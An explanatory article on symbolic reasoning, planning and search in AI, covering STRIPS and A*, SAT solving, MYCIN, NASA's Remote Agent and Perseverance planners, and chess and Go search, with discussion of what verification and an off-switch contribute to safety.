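# Symbolic reasoning, planning and search in AI, and their bearing on safety

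## What symbolic reasoning, planning and search are

Symbolic artificial intelligence is a family of methods that compute with facts, rules, goals, and descriptions of what actions do, all stated explicitly in a form people can read. *Symbolic AI* (Eiter, 2024) quotes a definition by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that includes logic, search, and human-readable representations of problems. Automated planning is the branch that works out sequences of actions. Heuristic search, which underlies much of planning, explores a very large set of possibilities without visiting all of them. Deep learning, the dominant approach today, instead stores what a network has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a fact that someone could look up.

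### A planning task, worked through

A planner is a program that takes an initial state, a goal and a list of actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The usual notation for these inputs goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described each action by its name, its preconditions (what must hold before the action is possible) and its effects, given as a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete.

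Three blocks, A, B and C, start with C on A, and with A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Three kinds of fact are enough to describe any arrangement of the blocks: on(x, y), ontable(x), and clear(x), meaning that nothing is on top of x. Two actions are enough to reach the goal. In both, x and y stand for different blocks.

| Action | Preconditions | Add | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
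| unstack(x, y): take x off y and put it on the table | on(x, y), clear(x) | ontable(x), clear(y) | on(x, y) |
| stack(x, y): lift x from the table onto y | ontable(x), clear(x), clear(y) | on(x, y) | ontable(x), clear(y) |

The initial state is the set {on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C)}. Planners normally treat any fact missing from the set as false, so there is no need to list that A is not clear. In *AI Planning*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024) define an action as applicable if the state contains all its preconditions, and the new state as the old one minus the delete list plus the add list.

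Two actions are applicable at the start. One is stack(B, C), and it looks attractive because it achieves half the goal at once. It also buries A under two blocks, and the planner would have to take the tower apart again. The other is unstack(C, A), and from there the solution runs as follows:

1. unstack(C, A) gives {ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C)}.
2. stack(B, C) gives {on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B)}.
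3. stack(A, B) gives {on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A)}, which contains both goal facts.

No shorter plan exists, since each of the three blocks has to move at least once.

The add and delete lists were a way to deal with the frame problem, the need to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated planning as pure theorem proving, the programmer had to supply a separate axiom for each of these things. For example, when a robot moved, each box that stayed where it was needed its own axiom. Nilsson and Fikes instead adopted the convention that an action's description names only what changes, and everything else stays the same.

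Most planners now read a descendant of this notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task has two parts, a domain that describes the actions and a problem that gives one initial state and one goal, so the same domain can be used with any number of problems. Later versions and related languages cover durations, deadlines, numerical resources and actions with uncertain outcomes. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) distinguishes planners by the plan quality they aim for. Optimal planners always return a best possible plan, satisficing planners look for a good plan without guaranteeing the best, and agile planners return any valid plan as fast as they can.

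### Search with an estimate: A*

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, if we ignore where on the table they are, so a program can try them all. Ten blocks can stand in 58,941,091 arrangements, and the number keeps rising steeply with each added block. A planner therefore needs some indication of which states to explore first.

The standard algorithm is A* (read "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced for finding cheapest paths through a graph. It scores every state n that it has reached by

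f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The algorithm keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded. It takes the one with the lowest f off the list, generates the states that can follow it, scores those, and repeats. It stops when the state it takes off the list is a goal. For road maps the paper suggests the airline distance to the destination as h, because no road can be shorter than that.

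Suppose two routes lead from S to G. The route through P has steps of length 1 and 6, for a total of 7, and the route through Q has steps of length 4 and 2, for a total of 6. Let h(P) = 4 and h(Q) = 2. The true remaining distances are 6 and 2, so neither estimate is too high. Expanding S gives f(P) = 1 + 4 = 5 and f(Q) = 4 + 2 = 6. A* expands P first, which puts G on the list with a score of 7. It does not stop yet, because Q is still on the list with a score of 6. It expands Q, which lowers G's score to 6, then takes G off the list and returns the shorter route.

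If h(Q) is instead 5, well above the true value of 2, Q's score becomes 9. After the algorithm expands P, G has a score of 7 and Q has 9, so it takes G and returns the wrong route.

Hart and colleagues proved that the first outcome is general. Suppose A* is about to stop at a goal it reached by a route that costs more than C, the cost of the cheapest route. That goal's f is above C. Some state on the cheapest route must still be on the list, and A* must have reached it in the cheapest way. That state's g is therefore exact and its h is no higher than the true remaining cost, so its f is at most C. A* always takes the state with the lowest f, so it would have taken this state before the goal, which is a contradiction. The proof requires every step to cost at least some fixed positive amount, and h never to overestimate the remaining cost. A heuristic that never overestimates is called "admissible".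 Setting h to zero everywhere is also admissible, but it is uninformative, so the search expands many more states.

Planning tasks have no straight-line distance to use as a heuristic. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) explains that planners get their heuristic by solving an easier version of the task. The most useful easier version ignores the delete lists, so facts stay true once they become true. In the blocks example, the simplified task needs two more actions after unstack(C, A), so f = 1 + 2 = 3. After the tempting stack(B, C) it needs three, so f = 1 + 3 = 4 (the real task needs four more actions, so the estimate is still low). A* therefore takes the right first step. Finding the shortest solution to the simplified task is hard in general, so planners approximate it. Chen and colleagues list some approximations that stay admissible and others, such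 as the one in the planner FF, that give up the guarantee for speed.

### Inference from rules, and satisfiability solvers

Logical inference works out what follows from a set of statements. The simplest version uses if-then rules, such as "if the valve is stuck, the pressure rises" and "if the pressure rises, the alarm sounds". In forward chaining, a program starts from a known fact, such as the stuck valve, and applies the two rules in turn to conclude that the alarm sounds. In backward chaining, it starts from the conclusion it is trying to establish. To find out whether the alarm will sound, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion, which leads it to the rule about pressure, and then asks the user whether the valve is stuck.

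Satisfiability (SAT) solvers accept logical statements in less restricted forms. A solver takes a formula over variables that can each be true or false, and determines whether any assignment of values makes the whole formula true. For example, suppose an airlock has an inner door, an outer door and a green light. Its control logic has one rule that the inner door is open only if the light is green, and a second that the outer door is open only if the light is not green. To check whether both doors can ever be open together, an engineer gives the solver these two rules and two further conditions, that the inner door is open and that the outer door is open. The first door being open implies that the light is green, and the second being open implies that it is not. The solver therefore reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that none of the eight combinations of the three variables satisfies the formula.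 If she had forgotten the second rule, the solver would have returned a concrete example of the fault, with both doors open and the light green.

Eight combinations are easy to check by hand, but practical formulas can have millions of variables, and solvers handle many of them by exploiting their structure. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends the method beyond true-or-false variables to statements about numbers and other data, such as "the pressure is below 90 and the flow is at least twice the leak".

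### What a guarantee covers

A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal according to its world model, the description of how actions change the world. A sound planner can therefore return an impossible plan if its model is wrong. Suppose the blocks domain left clear(x) out of the preconditions of stack. The planner would then return a plan of only two steps, stack(B, C) followed by stack(A, B). The plan is correct according to the faulty model, since both goal facts end up true, but it leaves A on B, B on C, and C on A, a ring of blocks resting on nothing.

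A method is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. If a complete planner has enough time and memory to finish searching a finite problem and finds no plan, then no plan exists. A method is optimal if the solution it returns minimizes the chosen measure, such as plan length. A method can have any of these properties without the others. For example, an agile planner may be sound and complete but return plans much longer than necessary.

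The remaining terms are about checking systems. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, such as "the two airlock doors are never open together". Testing checks whether the system meets the specification in some cases. Formal verification proves mathematically that it does so in every case that the model of the system covers. Model checking does this by searching all the states the system can reach for one that breaks the specification. In the three-block example, a model checker would visit all 13 arrangements and confirm, for instance, that no block ever has two others directly on top of it.

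Eiter describes the work on symbolic model checking prompted by the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor as a landmark, and reports that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft use verification. He also notes that verification is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every instance. The practical successes come from advances in SAT solving and the structure of particular systems.

### What these methods cost

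Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any solution is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Computer scientists assume, but have not proved, that no algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time.

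Part of the reason is that a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves. Memory is a smaller problem than running time. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps exists, a program can try every possible midpoint state and check whether one plan of half the length leads to it and another leads from it to the goal, reusing the same memory for each check. But this procedure takes far too long to be practical.

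More surprisingly, the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". The exact complexity with one precondition and one effect was still unsettled when *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) examined it.

These are worst cases, though, and the difficulty of planning depends heavily on the domain and on the kind of plan required. In the blocks world, a planner can always find some plan easily by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of that kind. Geffner describes a solver's job as delaying exponential growth in computation for as long as possible, and credits regular competitions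 between planners with separating the ideas that work from those that only seem promising in theory. Planners can still be useful despite the theorem, but it does mean that nobody can promise in advance that one will finish in time on a new kind of problem.

The second difficulty is building the model. Somebody has to decide which facts matter, name them, and write down every action correctly, and the ring of blocks shows how small a mistake can be. Researchers have methods for learning such models from data, but in the traditional approach an engineer recognises the structure of the problem and the planner only exploits it. This is feasible for blocks, warehouses or circuits, but it mostly was not for the everyday world. Eiter lists vision and deeper language understanding among the things that early symbolic systems could not do and that symbolic methods still struggle with. A photograph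 contains no fact such as on(C, A), and nobody managed to write rules that reliably extract one from the pixels of an arbitrary scene.

Common sense was hard to program for a related reason, since people use an indefinite amount of it without stating it. Geffner recalls that the hand-written programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated. Some researchers responded by trying to write down the missing knowledge, as in the long-running Cyc project. Others built expert systems, which covered a domain narrow enough for all the relevant knowledge to fit into the program.

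### MYCIN, an expert system for infections

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its developers, describes its two main parts. The knowledge base held mostly if-then rules from specialists, and the inference engine was a separate program that applied them. MYCIN reasoned mainly by backward chaining. It started from the question of what to treat, worked back through the rules, and prompted the doctor for any facts it lacked. Many rules carried a number for the strength of the evidence, because medical rules are rarely certain. A doctor could ask the program to justify a recommendation, and its explanation drew on the rules it had used.

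In 1979 the team published a test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reprints it in edited form. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

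The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, and neither did three of the five specialists or the actual treatment.

The study was better designed than many later evaluations of medical software. Blinding was important because the team had found an earlier unblinded study hard to interpret. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 (65%), only two more than the best specialist. The study used only ten cases, chosen for difficulty and variety, so it does not show how the program would have performed on an ordinary ward. The results suggest that a few hundred explicit rules matched specialists on one narrow task.

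MYCIN never went into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter from the project, attributes this to practical problems. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and doctors would have had to type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team stopped active work on the program in 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its knowledge base out of date. Anyone with the expertise could have read and corrected its rules, but someone would have had to keep updating them.

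### Neural networks, and how to join them to symbols

A neural network acquires its knowledge through training. It is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable weights. In the most common kind of training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets rewards for its actions instead of known answers, and it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, to collect more reward. A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and to reason. Neural networks can handle photographs and ordinary speech, where hand-written rules failed, and research has largely moved to them, a shift often summed up by Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Geffner contrasts learners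 with solvers. A learner derives a function from experience and then applies it quickly, but the function is opaque. A solver needs no training and computes each answer afresh from a model, so its answers are only as good as that model.

Neurosymbolic systems combine a network with a symbolic method. The computer scientist Henry Kautz, in a lecture in 2020, sorted the combinations into six types:

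- Symbols go in and symbols come out, and everything in between is a network. A language model that reads and writes words fits this description.
- A symbolic search calls a network as a subroutine. The Go program AlphaGo works this way, with networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions for a search through possible continuations.
- A network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them.
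- A symbolic program generates or labels the examples on which a network trains.
- Engineers build logical rules into the structure of the network itself.
- A network calls a symbolic engine in the course of its own work, as when a language model sends an equation to an algebra program.

Safety depends a good deal on where the symbolic part of a system is used. If it comes last, it can reject bad outputs. For example, a checker (a program that tests an output against a specification) can examine each plan a network proposes. If the symbolic part was used only to produce training examples, the running system contains no explicit symbolic reasoning, and the network is as hard to inspect as any other.

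### Four claims about safety

People who recommend explicit methods on grounds of safety tend to make several claims at once. There are four, and they can come apart.

The blocks planner pursues on(A, B) and on(B, C) because its input file lists them as the goal, and anyone can read that file before the program runs. A trained policy contains no such line, so its developers have to infer its goal from its behaviour. However, reading a planner's goal does not reveal everything that will happen on the way to it, because the plan may violate conditions that the author forgot to write down.

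A second claim is that the output can be checked. Finding a plan may take exponential time, but checking one means replaying it action by action and testing the preconditions at each step, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. The same checker works whether the plan came from a planner, a person or a language model. Checking requires a specification of what counts as correct. MYCIN had readable rules but no such specification for its prescriptions. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight raters chose penicillin, which the other four raters judged unacceptable.

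Another claim is that symbolic planning allows constraints to be enforced. If nothing may rest on block C, an engineer can add that condition to the preconditions of the stack action. A sound planner will then never return a plan that breaks the rule, and a complete one will report that the tower is impossible. Training a network to avoid something usually makes it rarer, which is a weaker result. The constraint still holds only in the planner's model of the world, so if a camera mistakes C for B, the planner will put a block on C.

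Finally, the scope is bounded. The blocks planner has only two actions. MYCIN chose among 120 organisms and could only give advice. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN project's book, lists a "closed world" with a small, fixed vocabulary among the conditions for building such a system at all. A narrow vocabulary limits the ways a program can surprise its designers, but it also means the program cannot represent anything they left out, including dangers.

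## NASA's Remote Agent: a planner in command of a spacecraft

In May 1999 a planner took charge of a NASA spacecraft for the first time. Deep Space 1 had launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine and a control program called the Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built. Ground teams normally write out a spacecraft's commands in time order and make sure the sequence respects every known constraint. As Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, operators instead gave the Remote Agent goals for a period of time, and it worked out the commands on board.

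### From a goal to a command

The Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner and scheduler turned goals into a plan, the executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the spacecraft's condition. A smaller component, the mission manager, passed goals to the planner a few at a time.

The planner had to handle durations and overlapping activities, which the blocks example did not involve. Its plans therefore consisted of parallel timelines, such as one for the spacecraft's orientation, one for the camera and one for power. The domain model contained rules of the form "if activity A is in the plan, activity B must also be in it at a certain time relative to A". For example, a rule might require the camera to be on throughout an exposure.

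One goal was to photograph asteroids so that the spacecraft could determine its own position. The mission manager combined this goal with the others for the same period and with the expected state of the spacecraft. The planner then obtained a list of asteroids to photograph from the navigation software, and the time needed to turn towards each one from the attitude-control software. It searched for a conflict-free arrangement of turns, exposures and engine firings, and could drop low-priority asteroids if there wasn't time for all of them. The executive broke down each activity in the plan into commands and sent them. Livingstone monitored the commands and sensor readings, and used a model of the spacecraft to infer whether each device had responded.

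The plan was to switch the camera off after it had taken its pictures. To test replanning, the team had the software simulate a switch that was stuck on. When a command fails, the executive can try another method or request a recovery action from Livingstone. Neither can free a stuck switch, so the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe idle state, and requested a new plan that started from that state. The planner typically had one to four hours to produce a plan. The new plan covered the remaining goals with the camera left on.

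A few months before the experiment, the managers of Deep Space 1 asked the team not to switch the camera off at all, because they were worried about the effect on its temperature. The team used the simulated fault for this too, keeping it active for the whole flight scenario so that the Remote Agent could never switch the camera off.

### Model checking the executive

A correct plan can still fail if the program that carries it out has a fault. The executive ran many tasks at once, and some errors in this kind of program appear only when the processor switches between tasks in a particular order. In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, a group at Ames examined part of the executive with the SPIN model checker. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the study in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

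One part of the Remote Agent prevents tasks from working against each other. If one task needs the camera on and another needs it off, whichever comes first locks the camera's state in a table. A locked state can still change unexpectedly, for example if the camera fails. A background task, the daemon, has to detect this and interrupt any task that relies on the lock.

SPIN could not read Lisp, the language of the executive, so the group translated the code by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and locks. This took about 12 person-weeks. They then wrote two specifications. The first required a task to release all its locks before it ended, and the second required that if a locked state failed, every task relying on it would eventually stop. The checking took about a week, with each run lasting at most 20 seconds, and led the group to five errors.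 One violated the first specification, three violated the second, and the last was a harmless inefficiency. All five were also in the original Lisp, and the programmers thought they would probably not have found them otherwise.

One of the errors was in the daemon. The daemon runs in a loop, in which it checks the table of locks and then goes to sleep until a new event wakes it. To avoid sleeping through an event that arrives while it is busy, it keeps a count of events and goes to sleep only if the count has not changed. This leaves a small gap:

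1. The daemon checks the table and finds everything in order.
2. It looks at the count, sees no new events, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked state fails. The count goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the signal has no effect on a task that is still awake.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without having noticed the failure.

The fix is to put the check and the sleep into a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. Ordinary testing reveals the error only if an event happens to arrive between the check and the sleep. SPIN found the error because it tries every order in which the modelled tasks can run.

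### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team soon became worried because the planner was searching along a different path than it had in ground tests. They later found that the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the test machine, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Its plan was still correct. The planner also replanned successfully after the camera fault, and the Remote Agent took its pictures and started the ion engine.

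Around seven on Tuesday morning, about 20 hours into the experiment, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as expected. The executive was stuck, although the rest of the program and the spacecraft were working normally. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the experiment, which had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

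By late afternoon they had found the cause, the same kind of gap in a different part of the executive. This time it left two tasks each waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. The first task checked for new events and found none, but a signal from the second task arrived before the first had paused. The first then paused to wait for a signal it had already missed, while the second waited for a signal that the first would send only after resuming.

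The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests. The 1997 study could not have caught it, because programmers wrote this code after the study ended. Havelund and colleagues add that the study was meant to evaluate model checking, and that they had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify the whole executive. NASA had known about this type of error for two years and still flew with an instance of it. A model checker's result applies only to the code in the model, so engineers have to repeat the check when the program grows.

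The team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it overnight, together with a patch for the deadlock. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the scenario but declined the patch, because they considered it insufficiently tested and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team therefore flew with the known fault and a procedure for coping with it. The Remote Agent team had been making similar choices for months. Its change control board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, and it rejected more of them as the flight approached. Any fix would alter a system that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was no time to repeat them all.

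The deadlock did not recur on Friday. In a separate problem, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the state of the ion engine, so the Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft no longer matched reality. The mismatch proved harmless, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

That weekend, the group at Ames tried to find out whether its tools could have caught the deadlock. The group had the source code but no contact with the people who had debugged it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who were not told where the suspected error was, modelled those lines in Java. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock with Java PathFinder, a program the group had been developing since 1997 to translate Java into SPIN's input language. The result is weaker evidence than an unprompted discovery, because the group knew there was an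 error and that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Several members also recognised the pattern from 1997. The result still suggests that a focused check can take days instead of months.

In both studies the group decided informally which details to leave out. For example, the event counter in the Java model goes 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0, which keeps the number of states small but makes three events in a row look the same as none. Nobody had proved that such simplifications preserve every error, so if SPIN had found no errors, that would not have proved the Lisp code correct. The errors it did find were easier to trust, because the group could look for each one in the original code. The group later built a tool that computes such simplifications automatically and checks them with a theorem prover, although an engineer still has to choose which details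 to keep.

### The off-switch

The deadlock did little harm, partly because either the ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely with a single command. All communication between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through a small program in the conventional flight software, and this program could cut the connection at any time. Nayak and colleagues say this safeguard was important in convincing the managers of Deep Space 1 that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

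The switch also narrowed what the team had to test for safety. With it in place, the Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, computing time or bandwidth, or by sending improper commands. The team tested the first possibility by making the Remote Agent run a script that used up these resources. For the second, engineers reviewed records of the expected scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules.

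The off-switch suited this failure because the spacecraft was in no danger while the executive was stuck, and a team monitoring it around the clock knew which command should have come next. An off-switch would be much less useful against a command that causes damage immediately or an error that nobody notices.

### Testing the planner

The planner showed no faults during the experiment. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) distinguishes two ways it could have failed, by producing an incorrect plan or by not producing one in time. Nobody would be able to review a plan before the spacecraft executed it, so the testers needed confidence in every plan the planner might produce. Ideally they would have proved that the domain model always leads to plans that meet the requirements. They thought this was almost certainly undecidable in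 general, so they relied on testing.

The testers built a program that automatically checked each plan against the domain model, which could reveal faults in the planner's search. Because the domain model could itself be wrong, the program also checked each plan against a small set of requirements that the testers had written in formal logic. Spacecraft experts reviewed an English version of these requirements. But the program could not detect a requirement that everyone had forgotten, or one that the English version described wrongly.

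The planner had billions of possible inputs. The testers described them with 20 parameters, picked a few values for each, and chose cases that covered every pair of values at least once. They added a second set in which each case differed from a standard scenario in only one value, which made failures easier to explain. With some interface tests, the total was 289 cases. Getting through them took nearly six work-weeks, although running them took only a tenth of a week. The testers spent most of the time updating the tests whenever the model or its inputs changed and working out why cases had failed.

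The two sets of tests found 88% of the recorded bugs that led to an incorrect plan or to no plan in time. They found only about half of the bugs in the planner's interfaces and search engine. Smith and colleagues had no way to measure how much of the planner's possible behaviour the tests had covered, and they say they had no objective measure of its reliability.

In most of the problems found in early 1999, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time, and small changes to the problem it was solving were enough to cause this. The team had assumed in its tests that turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The team had also compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to undo its choices much more often. One failure depended on the exact values of three durations, so tests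 covering pairs of values could not reliably catch it.

The team had no time to redo the whole test suite, so they concentrated on the moment when the planner might have to replan. They identified 25 points when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for that case too.

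### Planning for the Perseverance rover

NASA now uses an onboard planner in routine operations. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that one has controlled the Perseverance rover since October 2023. Before that, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed in advance, so it could sit idle when an activity finished early. The planner now adjusts the schedule to actual durations and conditions. It had executed over 12,000 activities by December 2025, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

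*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler with a more modest task than that of the Remote Agent's planner. It considers activities in order of priority and does not backtrack, so it does not move an activity it has already placed to make room for another. It can therefore miss schedules that a more thorough search would find, but it avoids the kind of long search that made the Remote Agent's planner run out of time. Slides from JPL (2025) give saving computation as the reason for this design.

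In December 2025 JPL had a language model plan two of Perseverance's drives. Human drivers normally study the terrain and lay out waypoints for the rover to follow. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that for these drives Anthropic's Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

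A trained network offers no guarantee that its routes are safe, so the engineers relied on checks before the upload. They ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. The simulation was not a proof, but the engineers had less to establish than in the Remote Agent's tests, because they needed to know only whether these two routes were safe, not whether every route the model might propose would be.

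According to JPL, the model created the route without input from human route planners, but this is true only of the first draft. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The drivers adjusted the route in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where images from the ground, which the model had not been given, showed the ripples more clearly than images from orbit. The rover's own navigation system could also steer around obstacles between waypoints. Anthropic says the engineers estimate that using the model this way will halve route-planning time, but the company has an interest in the result and the trial consisted of only two drives.

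## Chess and Go: what search adds to learning

The Remote Agent's testers had to allow for mistakes in its domain model. Chess and Go don't have this problem, because their rules specify exactly what every move does, but they add an opponent who works against the plan. They also allow unusually clean comparisons, because programmers have built strong players from search and hand-written knowledge, from search and a trained network, and from a network almost alone.

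### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A plan in chess cannot be a fixed sequence of moves, because the opponent chooses every other move. Minimax search assumes that both sides will play their best moves. The program looks a certain number of moves ahead, and an evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line, with higher scores for positions that favour the program. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position the lowest score among the positions that can follow if it is the opponent's turn, and the highest if it is the program's.

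Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | at most 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Move A is worth 3, because the opponent would choose the reply that leads to 3. The first reply to move B leads to 2, so B is worth at most 2 whatever the other reply leads to. A is already better, so the program skips that other reply. Move C is worth 4, so the program plays it.

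This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two running scores the program compares, which track the best result each side can already guarantee. It always returns the same value as the full search, but the amount of work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program had started with C, it could have skipped one reply to A as well as one to B. An essay from the Computer History Museum estimates that pruning can cut the moves a chess program has to consider at each turn from 38 to about 6. Since 6 times 6 is 36, which is close to 38, the program can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same work.

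Even so, the search usually has to stop long before the game ends, so its result depends on the scores given to the positions where it stops.

### Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). AlphaZero gets its scores from a neural network and uses a different search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move, indicating how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

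The search builds its tree through many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the way there. To decide which move to follow, the program uses a rule called PUCT. In its usual form, the rule picks the move with the highest

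Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far for the player whose turn it is, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c determines how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search eventually returns to moves it has neglected.

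For example, suppose c is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, 15 have tried A, with an average value of 0.1, and one has tried B, with a value of 0.2. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.3, and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.6, so the next simulation tries B. If the positions after B keep getting good values, the search will try B more often. If they get bad ones, B's average falls and the search goes back to A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations.

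The network estimates which moves are worth examining and how good a position is. The search works out where those moves lead by applying the rules exactly, one move at a time, and can reveal that a move the network rated highly loses a piece five moves later.

Search also provides the network's training data. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, using 800 simulations for each move. For each position, training then reduces

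(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the final result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is the share of simulations that each move received, and p is the network's probability for that move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.) The network thus learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to work out, and the next games start from a better network.

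Silver and colleagues suggest that this search suits a network because it averages evaluations over many positions, which lets the network's errors cancel out. Minimax passes the largest errors up the tree, because it always picks the highest or lowest score. Averaging only helps if the errors differ from one position to the next, which turns out to be important in Go.

### Four chess programs

Elo points are the usual measure of players' strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 points above can expect about 91%. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable, so the last column of this table cannot be used to rank the four programs.

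| Program | Evaluation | Search | Positions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | about 8,000 hand-designed features | alpha-beta | 126 million a second | beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | large network | Monte Carlo tree search | 80,000 a second | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish with a network (2020) | small network | alpha-beta | over 50 million a second | about 90 Elo points above its hand-written evaluation |
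| DeepMind's transformer (2024) | large network | none | about 30 a move | Elo of 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs |

An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. In *Deep Blue*, its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) write that they spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, raising the number of features it could recognise from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Their account gives chess knowledge a larger role than the Computer History Museum's essay does, which takes the common view that Deep Blue won through raw speed. The team also more than doubled the number of special chess chips, so we cannot tell from the two matches how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from speed. Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts search, along with learning, among the methods that benefit most from more computing power.

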